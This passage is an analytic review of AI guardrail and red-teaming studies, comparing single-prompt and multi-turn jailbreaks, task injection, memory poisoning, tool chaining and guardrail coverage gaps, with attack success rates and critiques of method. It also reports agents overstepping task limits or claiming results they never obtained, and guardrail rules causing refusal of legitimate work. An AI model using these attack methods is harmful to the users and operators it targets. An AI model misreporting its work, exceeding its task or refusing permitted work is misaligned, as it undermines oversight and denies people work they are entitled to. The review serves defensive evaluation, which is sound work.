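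In the column without a guardrail, which is the control, the models gave harmful help about as often after paraphrasing as before, so the new wording hadn't made the requests harmless or unintelligible.

With the early gate and Qwen2.5 7B, no dialogue in the original wording ended in harmful help, but 29 of the 250 paraphrases did. Testing only the original wording would have missed these failures.

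The paraphrases also state the user's intent less openly, so the new wording is only part of the explanation. The researchers counted an average of 0.67 explicit signs of intent per prompt, down from 1.27, and found much more indirect phrasing. The early gate therefore had less evidence of intent, and even a careful human might have hesitated over some of these requests. A third version of the prompts, with new vocabulary but intent as explicit as in the originals, would separate the two effects.

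The late gate has practically no gap, probably because it reads the model's reply, where a plan for manipulating someone is recognisable however the user asked for it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one style of rewriting, fixed in advance. It doesn't show how well the gate would work against an attacker who rewords each request after a refusal, as attackers did in the later retests of published defences.

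### False alarms among victims

The main results provide little evidence about over-blocking, because the researchers identified the victims for HRGuard and the gates skipped their dialogues. The false positive rate was zero by design. When the researchers withheld this information, the late gate fired in 7.6% of victims' dialogues with Llama 3.2 3B and 5.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures are more useful because a deployed guardrail seldom has this information.

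Victims' dialogues are difficult benign controls because they share so much vocabulary with the attacks. But the benchmark has no everyday conversations about relationships, so it can't measure how often HRGuard would interrupt them.

### Persona Guardrail: one message at a time

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail without running an agent. The guardrail, which Uber uses on its own agents, has a fast language model compare each user message, and later each reply, with a written description of the agent's purpose and answer "allow" or "block".

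The PAGE benchmark has 2,180 messages for four imaginary agents that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. It labels user turns and agent turns separately, because the input check and the output check do different jobs. A reply confirming an unauthorised transfer should be blocked even if the user's message looked innocent. But the published results pool the two kinds of turn, so they don't show which check is weaker.

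The researchers gave the guardrail different descriptions of the agent's job and counted its decisions on 2,000 of the messages:

| Description supplied | Forbidden messages blocked | Benign messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General summary | 747 of 996 (75.0%) | 37 of 1,004 (3.7%) |
| List of forbidden requests | 508 of 996 (51.0%) | 87 of 1,004 (8.7%) |
| List of allowed requests, revised once | 949 of 996 (95.3%) | 36 of 1,004 (3.6%) |
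| Both lists | 976 of 996 (98.0%) | 82 of 1,004 (8.2%) |

The revised list of allowed requests gave the best overall accuracy, with a block rate of 95.3% and a false positive rate of 3.6%. Pal and colleagues revised the list by studying the guardrail's errors, which could have overfitted it to those test messages, but the rates were almost the same on messages they had not used for the revision.

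About half of the forbidden messages are harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking assistant for a poem. The general summary already blocked 92.6% of the attacks, and the revised list raised that to 97.0%. Of the 202 additional messages that the revised list blocked, about 180 were only off topic. Blocking those may be valuable to Uber, but the overall improvement from 75.0% to 95.3% overstates the gain in security.

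Using both lists blocked 27 more forbidden messages, but also 46 more legitimate ones. Attacks are usually much rarer in real traffic than in a test set, so in real use an even larger share of the extra blocked messages would be legitimate.

The false positive rate also depends on a labelling decision. PAGE has another 180 messages that combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one, and the guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. The false positive rate stays at 3.6% if those blocks count as correct, but rises to 17.1% if the tester thinks the legitimate part should have gone through. A test plan should specify how to label these messages before anyone sees the results.

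### What Persona Guardrail's test leaves out

PAGE's agent turns are prepared in advance, and no tool runs during the test. Pal and colleagues say their results "do not measure end-to-end prevention" of prompt injection through outside material or of unauthorised actions along the way. For example, a payment could go through before the output check examines the reply that reports it.

They also say that their results do not show that the guardrail protects against multi-turn attacks. It judges each message without the earlier conversation, so it is vulnerable to gradual escalation. They plan to develop a version that considers the conversation.

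The researchers did try attacker models that could make several attempts. They report that the guardrail blocked over 85% of attacks even when the strongest attacker had the full list of allowed requests. But the attacker models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, so a more willing attacker might succeed more often.

Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% on live traffic, but does not give the counts behind them. Its monitoring also records how much traffic the guardrail blocks, but Pal and colleagues rightly warn that this is not an error rate. A rise in blocks could mean more attacks or more mistakes, and only testing with correctly labeled messages can show which. The system also rejects about 2.1% of prompts for being too long before they reach the guardrail. If most of those came from ordinary users, the reported false-block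 rate must exclude them.

### The same scripts with the guardrail on and off

Running the same scripts with and without the guardrail shows which attacks the guardrail stops and which the model would refuse anyway. Suppose a developer runs 100 scripts against a finance assistant with its guardrail on, and 5 forbidden payments go through, for a block rate of 95%. With the guardrail off, the same scripts produce 30 forbidden payments. If the 5 are among those 30, the guardrail made the difference in 25 of the 95 blocked scripts, and the model alone would have stopped the other 70.

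The developer should compare the results script by script, because a guardrail can make things worse. It might fix the agent's behavior on 30 scripts and break it on 5, and the totals would show only a net gain of 25.

Dai and Wang (2027) ran a comparison of this kind in *AGENTGUARD*, using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. Their guardrail, AgentGuard, consists of 15 detailed rules drawn from records of earlier failures. The agent loads the relevant rules as instructions, so nothing prevents it from ignoring them. The test has 100 tasks, each a series of programming jobs with one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. The comparison works the same way for scripts that escalate gradually, though these tasks do not.

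The agent attempted every task three times with AgentGuard and three times without it, always from a fresh copy of the same files. Reviewers called a run abnormal if the agent broke the limits of the task, for example by changing unrelated files or claiming a result it hadn't obtained. Abnormal runs fell from 207 of 300 (69.0%) to 80 of 300 (26.7%). Matching the tasks gives a fuller picture:

| | Abnormal with AgentGuard | Normal with AgentGuard |
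|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal without it** | 33 tasks | 41 tasks |
| **Normal without it** | 3 tasks | 23 tasks |

So 44 tasks changed, 41 for the better and 3 for the worse. Some of these changes are variation between runs, but chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers in each direction. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 41 to 3 would occur less than once in a hundred million attempts. Dai and Wang don't explain how they combined three runs into one verdict per task, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

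The test of HRGuard's late gate avoids this variation. Tan and colleagues applied the gate to dialogues they had already recorded, so the model's replies were identical with and without it. Using recorded dialogues works because the gate ends the dialogue when it fires. A guardrail that lets the agent continue needs fresh runs, since the agent would act differently afterwards.

In the same comparison, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs (19.3%) with AgentGuard's rules and in none without them. Runs in which it finished all the legitimate work fell from 147 to 126. The 95% interval for that change ranges from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, so there may have been no real loss, or quite a large one. Fully successful runs rose from 65 to 105. That is a real improvement, but it is much smaller than the drop of 127 in abnormal runs, which means that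 many runs became safer without finishing the job.

The benefit is less certain because the reviewers could see which runs had used AgentGuard, whose instructions appeared in the logs. The three reviewers agreed closely, but they may have shared the same expectations. The study also had no third condition with a general reminder to be careful, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the 15 rules themselves.

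### Passing the filter and causing harm

An attack that gets past a guardrail may still fail because the agent refuses or botches the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the two outcomes separately in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They gave a simulated household robot, with GPT-4o as its planner, 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones disguised by five attack methods. The bypass rate is the share of attacks in which the guardrail never intervened, and the harm rate is the share in which the robot brought about the dangerous result.

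The table shows the results for four of the guardrails. Llama Guard and EMBGuard are checking the text of the robot's plan.

| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Harm rate | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 47.7% | n/a | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
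| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

Even with no guardrail, more than half of the attacks caused no harm. A bypass rate therefore usually overstates the danger, by an amount that varies between guardrails. A fifth guardrail, RoboGuard, had a bypass rate of 82.1%, slightly worse than AgentSpec's, but its harm rate was lower than AgentSpec's, at only 23.9%.

Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to send a dangerous plan back for revision. This doesn't quite fit their definition of a bypass, because asking for a new plan is an intervention. They may have counted attacks that ended with an acceptable plan as bypasses.

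A guardrail can also intervene without preventing the harm. Under one of the five attacks, RoboSafe's harm rate (4.35%) was higher than its bypass rate (4.01%), so this must have happened at least once. RoboSafe checks each action just before the robot performs it, and by then the robot may already have done something dangerous.

RoboSafe had the lowest harm rate by far, but it intervened in 92.8% of the attacks and 91.0% of the safe tasks, so it barely distinguished between them. AgentSpec had little effect on safe tasks but reduced harm only modestly. The unguarded robot failed about a third of the safe tasks, so its completion rate is the right baseline for the others.

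### Actions the guardrail never sees

All of these rates assume that the guardrail had a chance to act. A check on tool calls sees only the actions that pass through it, and an agent may be able to affect the same computer in other ways. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, present a tool that measures this coverage. It makes an agent perform a fixed set of actions, then compares the guardrail's log with an independent record from the operating system. Each action falls into one of three groups:

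- Checked actions went through the guardrail.
- Bypassed actions took effect without the guardrail seeing them.
- Prevented actions failed because something else stopped them, such as a network restriction.

"Bypassed" has a narrower meaning here than in the robot study, where a guardrail could examine an attack and wrongly let it through.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 forbidden actions. The guardrail checks 80 and blocks 76 of them, and nothing stops the 20 it doesn't check. Its log shows a block rate of 95%, but the true rate is 76%. Of the 24 forbidden actions that take effect, 20 don't appear in the log. Making the guardrail's decisions more accurate could prevent at most 4 of the 24, so the developer would do better to move the check or close the routes that bypass it.

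Monitoring in the operating system catches nearly every action but doesn't reveal the contents, whereas a guardrail placed at the tool calls can read each request in full. Coverage tests can also have gaps. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent can act, but their standard set of actions uses only four. They base their conclusions about the others on an analysis of how the systems are designed.

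## Cisco and STING: single messages compared with conversations

A Cisco study of May 2026 tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations, and found very different attack success rates, though its design makes the size of the difference hard to interpret. The difference matters because single messages are easier to test, and a developer might reasonably hope to rely on them alone. STING and AgentLAB, two test frameworks from February 2026, extend the comparison to agents with tools.

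### Fifteen models, two kinds of test

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed-weight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. The models also faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt its messages to the replies. The study tested bare models rather than agents, so its results provide little evidence about whether agents would take forbidden actions.

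The table shows the ASR for nine of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
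| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Attack success rates rose ninefold for GPT-5.4 and fourfold for Gemini 3 Pro when attacks moved from single messages to conversations, but fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) wrongly reported that success rates climbed sharply for every model.

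Grok 4.1 Fast has a setting that makes the model reason before it answers. Turning it on cut the multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47%. Both configurations went through the same evaluation, so this comparison is better evidence than the gaps between single-prompt and conversation results. A developer who tests a model with reasoning on and then deploys it with reasoning off, perhaps to save money, could have a product much more vulnerable to attacks than the test suggested.

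Conley and Chang also sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Crescendo-style gradual escalation had the lowest ASR across all models, 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, 29.89%. The multi-turn rates therefore reflect a mixture of methods.

### What the Cisco comparison supports

Cisco's design can't establish that conversation makes most models much easier to attack, even though the table suggests it. The single prompts and the conversations differ in more than length, because Conley and Chang did not pair each conversation with a single prompt that had the same goal. The multi-turn ASR varied widely by goal, from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder. A different mix of goals would therefore change the gap between single-prompt and conversation results even if the models behaved exactly as before.

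Cisco's researchers also included prompts with high success rates to make the test hard. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but neither the single-message rate nor the conversation rate estimates how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use. If they chose harder prompts for one kind of test than for the other, that would also affect the gap between the two rates.

The two rates also count different things. The single-prompt rate is a share of prompts, while the multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, and a conversation contains about 4.8 attacks on average. Suppose every conversation had exactly that many. If Nova 2 Lite's successful attacks were packed into as few conversations as possible, about 8% of its conversations would contain one. If no conversation had more than one, the share would be 7.89% × 4.8, or about 38%. That is higher than the model's single-prompt rate of 34.05%,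 so the apparent 26-point improvement might disappear if Cisco counted conversations. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives a range of 25% to 100%.

The success labels came from Cisco's existing dataset. Conley and Chang did not judge the outcomes again, and they give no error rate for the labels. If the original judging was stricter for single replies than for long conversations, or the reverse, some of the gap would come from the judging.

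The models also ran without the system prompts and filters that a company would normally add. Some may still have had filters, though. In a post about Cisco's public leaderboard of model security, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley note that some cloud providers have built-in filters that testers cannot switch off. Chang told Help Net Security (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*) that guardrails reduce risk but do not eliminate it. She is probably right, but this study did not measure how much they reduce it.

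Cisco has a commercial interest in the results. In its post on the study, Cisco argues that protection has to come from outside the model and says the findings inform its product Cisco AI Defense. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), the company's earlier study of eight open-weight models, reported multi-turn rates 2 to 10 times as high as single-turn rates. The paper's disclaimer mentions "the value of professional AI security solutions" and warns that other people may not easily reproduce the results. The figures could still be right, but Cisco's commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent replication.

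Despite these objections, a single-prompt score is a poor guide to how a model will do in conversation. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had practically the same ASR on single prompts, 34.05% and 34.15%. In conversation, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest ASR of all 15 models, 7.89%, and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had the highest, 88.30%. Differences in units and difficulty between the tests apply to both models, so they can't easily explain the gap of about 80 points in conversation. Developers who need to know how a model will do in conversation should test that directly.

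*MultiBreak* (2026) provides some of the control that Cisco's study lacks. Its researchers used an automated attack generator to write single prompts with the same harmful goals as their multi-turn conversations, and the conversations succeeded more often. This is decent evidence that conversation can help an attacker, although a better generator of single prompts might have narrowed the gap. *MT-JailBench* (2026) adds that one multi-turn attack may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget, and so more chances to find something that works.

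### STING: a plan with adaptive follow-ups

STING tests whether an agent with tools will help carry out a harmful task over several turns. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues presented it in *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They took 44 tasks from AgentHarm, an existing benchmark of harmful requests to agents, and used four versions of each prompt, for 176 prompts in all.

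Four models run the attack. A strategist invents a harmless-looking user and divides the task into steps, usually three or four. An attacker then talks to the agent and tries to get it to complete the first step. After each reply, one judge checks whether the agent refused, and if it did not, another checks whether it completed the step. Based on their feedback, the attacker tries again or moves on to the next step. The attack succeeds when the agent has completed every step. If ten turns pass without success, STING tries a new plan, up to ten plans in total.

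Talokar and colleagues mainly report the AgentHarm score, which rises as the agent completes more of the harmful task. The score depends, for example, on whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and whether the calls had the intended effects. The table compares the original single prompts with STING and with X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that other researchers designed for chatbots.

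| Model | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans | X-Teaming, up to 5 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |

The score roughly doubled for Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's rise of five points could be due to chance, since each of its two scores has a margin of error of about six points.

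STING's comparison is better matched than Cisco's because both kinds of attack pursue the same tasks. But it still favours STING, which keeps the best score from up to ten plans, while the single prompt is tried only once. A fairer comparison would also try ten differently worded single prompts and keep the best result. Conversations aren't always more effective, since X-Teaming did worse than a single prompt on every model, even with up to five plans per task.

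The result also depends on which model writes the plans. Using weaker models for only the attacker and judges hardly changed the average score against Qwen3-Next, but using a weaker strategist as well lowered it from about 70 to 59. A low STING score could therefore come from poor planning as well as from a careful agent.

Unlike Conley and Chang, Talokar and colleagues checked their judges against human annotators. The annotators agreed with 99% of the completions flagged by the judge of completed steps, and that judge flagged 94% of the completions the annotators found. For the judge of refusals, the figures were 98% and 93%.

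STING's attack success rate (ASR) differs slightly from a measure of harmful action because an agent can sometimes satisfy a step by writing an answer from memory, without calling a tool. When the prompts for GPT-5.1 named the relevant tools, its AgentHarm score rose from 31.4 to 36.7 but its ASR fell from 49.8% to 38.6%.

Talokar and colleagues also tried several simple defences. Prompt Guard, a filter that checked the user's messages turn by turn, lowered Qwen3-Next's score in English by only 3.8%. OpenAI's moderation filter, which also checked the replies, lowered it by 12.5%. A short safety prompt lowered it by 38.9%, but also lowered the agent's performance on harmless tasks by 5.7%. The prompt's instruction to consider the whole conversation when looking for a harmful plan may explain why it worked better. Even with this prompt, the agent scored about 41, which is higher than the undefended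 agent's score on single prompts.

Llama Guard, a filter that can read the whole conversation, rejected 47.2% of AgentHarm's harmless prompts, so the researchers left it out of their main tests. Reading the whole conversation evidently isn't enough if the filter can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

The effect of reasoning was less clear than in Cisco's test of Grok. GPT-5.1 scored 34.1 with no reasoning, 30.3 with medium reasoning and 31.5 with high reasoning, but the differences are within the margin of error. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next completed less harmful work by the AgentHarm score, but its ASR in English was slightly higher. These results don't show that more reasoning reliably makes an agent safer.

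### When the first failure happens

Two agents can have the same ASR even if one can be broken almost immediately and the other only after a long time. Talokar and colleagues therefore record how many plans it takes to get the first success. If the third plan is the first to succeed, they record three, regardless of how many turns it took.

Some tasks never produce a success within ten plans. The analysis treats these as right-censored, a term from survival analysis, which studies the time until an event. Here it means that no attack had succeeded when testing stopped after ten plans, but a later one might have.

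The researchers plot the share of tasks on which the attack has succeeded after each number of plans. They summarise this curve by adding up its values:

$$\text{RMJD} = \sum_{s=1}^{10} D(s)$$

Here $D(s)$ is the share broken within the first $s$ plans, and RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Suppose there are only three plans, and one agent's shares are 40%, 60% and 60%, while another's are 10%, 20% and 60%. Both agents end with an ASR of 60%, but their shares add up to 1.6 and 0.9. The first agent's sum is higher because it usually fails sooner.

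Other studies measure how many turns pass before a model fails. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) records the first turn at which pressure from the user makes a model abandon a correct answer, and treats conversations without such a failure as censored after eight turns. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) does the same for the first unsafe reply within ten turns. A developer testing an agent could similarly record the turn of the first forbidden tool call.

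Censoring matters most when conversations have different lengths. Suppose a developer starts 100 conversations and 10 fail by turn 5. Another 30 end safely at turn 5 because their scripts are short, and 12 of the remaining 60 fail by turn 10. Dividing all 22 failures by 100 gives a failure rate of 22%, which treats the short conversations as if they had stayed safe for ten turns. The Kaplan–Meier method, which *SaFeR-Steer* and STING both use, multiplies the shares that survive each stage:

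$$\frac{90}{100} \times \frac{48}{60} = 0.72$$

This gives an estimated failure rate of 28% by turn 10. The estimate assumes that the short conversations would have failed at the same rate as the others if they had continued. That is reasonable if their length had nothing to do with risk, but wrong if a guardrail ended them because it detected an attack, as HRGuard's gates do. The developer should count those conversations separately, as blocks.

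### From a chance per turn to a chance per conversation

A small chance of failure on each turn can add up to a large one over a conversation. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing on every turn, and the turns are independent, its chance of getting through 20 turns without failing is $0.99^{20}$. The chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.182,$$

or about 18%. Over 5 turns it would be 4.9%, and over 50 turns 39.5%. A vendor could truthfully describe the same agent as 99% safe per turn or 82% safe per 20-turn conversation, so a rate means little unless the report also gives the unit and the length.

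This arithmetic offers another possible explanation for Cisco's gaps. Ten independent tries at GPT-5.4's single-prompt rate of 2.74% would produce at least one success 24.3% of the time, almost exactly its multi-turn rate. Seven tries at Gemini 3 Pro's single-prompt rate would do so 75.3% of the time, close to its multi-turn rate of 73.35%. Extra chances alone could therefore produce gaps this large, even if the earlier conversation did nothing to weaken the model. This doesn't establish that they did, because Cisco's attacks were not independent repetitions of its single prompts. Extra chances also could not explain the Nova models' lower multi-turn rates, because more tries can only increase the chance of a success.

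In practice, the chance of a forbidden action is rarely the same on every turn. In a scripted escalation, the first few messages contain no forbidden requests, so the chance is close to zero until the script reaches the risky request. STING has a similar pattern by design, since an agent cannot complete a three-step plan before completing the first two steps. The risk can also change as the context grows and the attacker adapts.

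The general formula allows for all this by giving each turn its own chance:

$$P(\text{failure by turn } n) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

The hazard $h_t$ is the chance of failing at turn $t$ after getting through all the earlier turns. If $h_t$ is 1% on every turn, the risk over 20 turns is about 18%, and stopping after 10 turns roughly halves it. If $h_t$ is zero for 19 turns and 18% on the last, the total risk is about the same, but stopping after 10 turns removes it entirely. You would need to record the turn of first failure to tell the two cases apart. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a hazard model with a separate baseline for each of 20 steps.

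The measured hazard can also change because the most vulnerable scenarios drop out early. Suppose that an agent has a 30% chance of failing on each turn in 20 of 100 scenarios and never fails in the other 80. About 6 of the 100 conversations fail on the first turn. At a constant 6% hazard, 71% of conversations would fail by turn 20, but only 20% do. No individual scenario becomes safer, but the hazard falls to 1.7% by turn 5 because most of the vulnerable conversations have already failed.

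STING's results are consistent with this. Raising the maximum number of plans from five to ten increased each model's AgentHarm score by only 3 to 5 points. STING had apparently found most of what it could with the first five plans, so extrapolating from them at a constant rate would have overstated the danger.

### AgentLAB: which attacks need many steps

Some attacks on agents work better with more turns, and others cannot work in a single turn. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) tested five types of attack with 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. An attacker model adapts its messages, or the hostile text it plants in the agent's environment, as the agent responds. The table gives the ASR for four of the six models tested.

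| Attack and turn limit | What the attacker does | Qwen-3 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking (7) | Persuades the agent to do a forbidden task | 78.1% | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining (20) | Requests harmless tool calls that cause harm together | 96.3% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting (15) | Plants text that gradually changes the agent's goal | 92.2% | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
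| Task injection (5) | Plants text that leads from the user's task to a hostile one | 93.1% | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Memory poisoning (12) | Plants false memories that affect a later task | 48.0% | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |

Jiang and colleagues also report an average for each model. They give 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but its five rates average 60.2%. The other models' averages are correct.

Tool chaining is the attack that most clearly needs several steps, because the harm comes from the combination of calls. It had the highest attack success rate on all six models, and even Claude, which resisted most other attacks well, failed 73.3% of the time. A rule that checks calls one at a time would probably miss this attack, so the guardrail needs to track what the agent has already done, such as reading a confidential file just before it tries to send a message outside the company.

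Memory poisoning also needs at least two stages. The attacker first gets a false memory stored, and the agent later retrieves it during another task. A test that resets the agent's memory after every conversation can't detect this. Objective drifting depends on repetition too. For example, a shopping agent told to find low prices might read page after page promoting a particular brand.

A persuasive user can often succeed sooner than one who uses tool chaining. Against Qwen-3, successful intent hijacking took an average of 4.6 turns, compared with 8.5 for tool chaining. But these averages leave out failed attacks, and hijacking was limited to 7 turns while tool chaining was allowed 20, so the true difference might be smaller. Recording failed attacks as censored at the turn limit would avoid this problem.

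Jiang and colleagues compared only one attack type, task injection, with a one-shot version. The longer attack raised the ASR from 2.1% to 21.5% for GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% for GPT-4o. It made little difference for Gemini (41.0% and 43.1%), and Claude blocked every attack of both kinds. The one-shot version was a standard message that told the agent to put the hostile task first. The longer attack was adaptive and more carefully written, so some of the increase may have come from better writing rather than more steps.

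They also varied the number of turns and the number of times the attacker could refine its text, in tests on GPT-4o and Qwen-3. Extra turns helped the attacker more than extra refinement. With task injection, the attack success rate against Qwen-3 levelled off at about 90% by the third turn, while the rate against GPT-4o climbed to about 80% by the fifth. A three-turn test would have found nearly all of Qwen-3's failures but missed some of GPT-4o's.

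The defences worked better against some of the five attack types than others. A detector that scans tool results for hostile instructions cut the success rate against Qwen-3 from 93.1% to 6.9% for task injection, but only from 48.0% to 41.2% for memory poisoning. Llama Guard cut it only from 78.1% to 73.3% for intent hijacking, but from 96.3% to 48.2% for tool chaining. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences built for one-shot attacks are hard to adapt to long ones. That conclusion is too broad, because the detector stopped most task injection, though their table of defences doesn't show how many legitimate tasks it also blocked.

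## Security Arena: the same attacks replayed and adapted

A fixed script can't exploit anything an attacker would learn from the agent's replies. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much that matters. They let attacker models adapt over many attempts in their benchmark, Security Arena, then replayed the successful attacks unchanged on the original target and on other models.

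### How a battle works

Each of Security Arena's 21 scenarios gives the defending model a role, a task and some text that the attacker controls. In one, an assistant lists the action items from a meeting transcript that the attacker partly wrote. The attack succeeds if a certain account number appears in an action item. Eleven scenarios are prompt injections, and six are attempts to extract private data. The other four involve unsafe output, an unapproved software package and the assistant's hidden instructions.

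Each trial, called a battle, lasts up to 15 rounds and stops at the first successful attack. In every round the attacker writes an input, and the defender answers it in a session with no record of earlier rounds. The attacker keeps its previous inputs, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program. This imitates a person who opens a new chat after each failure and uses what they learned. In Boiling the Frog, by contrast, the agent sees the whole conversation.

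Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, which gives nine pairings. Each pairing played five battles per scenario, for a total of 945.

### One round or fifteen

Jain and colleagues scored the same battles at several round cutoffs, as if each battle had ended at that round. The table shows the ASR for each defender, out of 315 battles.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
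|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

All three models look almost invulnerable after one round, but after 15 rounds attackers had won between 8% and 17% of battles, depending on the model. Those figures are not upper limits, because attackers were still gaining wins near the 15-round cap. The last five rounds added two wins against Opus, nine against GPT-5.4 and twelve against Gemini. The cap also affects the ranking, since GPT-5.4 resisted attacks slightly better than Opus over ten rounds and slightly worse over 15, though chance could explain either difference.

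The near-zero rate in the first round is partly due to the design. The researchers revised their scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds, which tends to remove scenarios in which the first message succeeds. The table is therefore good evidence that a one-round test can miss many successful attacks, but it is a poor guide to how often a single attack works on these models in general.

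The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives higher figures for the same battles, 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds, because they used a looser text-matching check before revising the scoring.

### What the attacker remembers

Fifteen rounds give an attacker more information, but also the larger search budget that *MT-JailBench* warned about. Attackers won 3 of the 945 battles in the first round. If each later round had independently carried the same chance of a win, they would have won just under 5% of battles within 15 rounds, but they won 11.4%. This suggests that repeated attempts alone don't explain the wins, although three first-round wins are too few to estimate that round's rate well.

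Jain and colleagues tested this by giving two groups of attackers the same limit of 15 attempts. One group could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback, and the other could not. Opus and GPT-5.4 attacked and defended in three scenarios, with 36 battles per group. Attackers with the history won 13 battles, and those without it won none.

Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, but 36 battles are too few to rule out a true rate above zero without history, since the 95% interval reaches nearly 10%. The benefit of history also depended heavily on the attacker. With history, Opus won 11 of its 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won only 2 of 18, so a team that uses a weak attacker model may see little difference between adaptive and scripted tests.

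An attacker without history differs somewhat from a fixed script because it writes each attempt without knowing what it has already tried, so it may produce 15 versions of one idea. A library of 15 varied scripts could do better. The experiment also gives the attacker either all of its history or none of it. A third group that saw its own attempts but not the replies would show how much of the gain came from avoiding repetition and how much from learning about the defender. Real attackers can usually read the replies, but they seldom get a verdict from the scoring program.

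### What the defender remembers

In another experiment, some defenders kept the battle's history while others started fresh each round. Opus attacked all three models in three scenarios. The researchers also varied the attacker's instructions, writing them for either a new session every round or one continuing conversation.

| Attacker's instructions assume | Defender starts afresh | Defender keeps the history |
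|---|---|---|
| New session each round | 31 of 54 (57.4%) | 17 of 54 (31.5%) |
| Continuing conversation | 2 of 54 (3.7%) | 8 of 54 (14.8%) |

With the first set of instructions, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender kept the conversation history, so a longer conversation does not always weaken an agent. The rate probably fell because a defender that can see several failed attacks is more likely to treat the next message as an attack.

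However, nearly all of the improvement from the defender's memory came from the meeting-notes scenario, where the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 in a scenario about a leaked password, and stayed at 5 in one about accepting a conference paper.

With the other set of instructions, keeping the history raised the ASR, though the numbers were small. An attacker whose instructions wrongly imply that the defender remembers earlier messages may write messages that make no sense in a fresh session. It is more realistic to compare the two cases where the instructions matched the defender's memory. The ASR in those cases was 57.4% for fresh sessions and 14.8% for a continuing conversation. Both the memory and the instructions differ between these cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

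The contents of the history probably matter as much as its length. While a battle continues, the defender's history consists of failed attacks, whereas a scripted escalation fills the history with harmless tasks the agent completed. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested identical cybersecurity requests after prepared histories that contained either a refusal or an acceptance. In 388 pairs, models complied 230 times (59%) after a refusal and 324 times (84%) after an acceptance. Security Arena's result is therefore compatible with the idea that completing a run of harmless tasks makes an agent more compliant.

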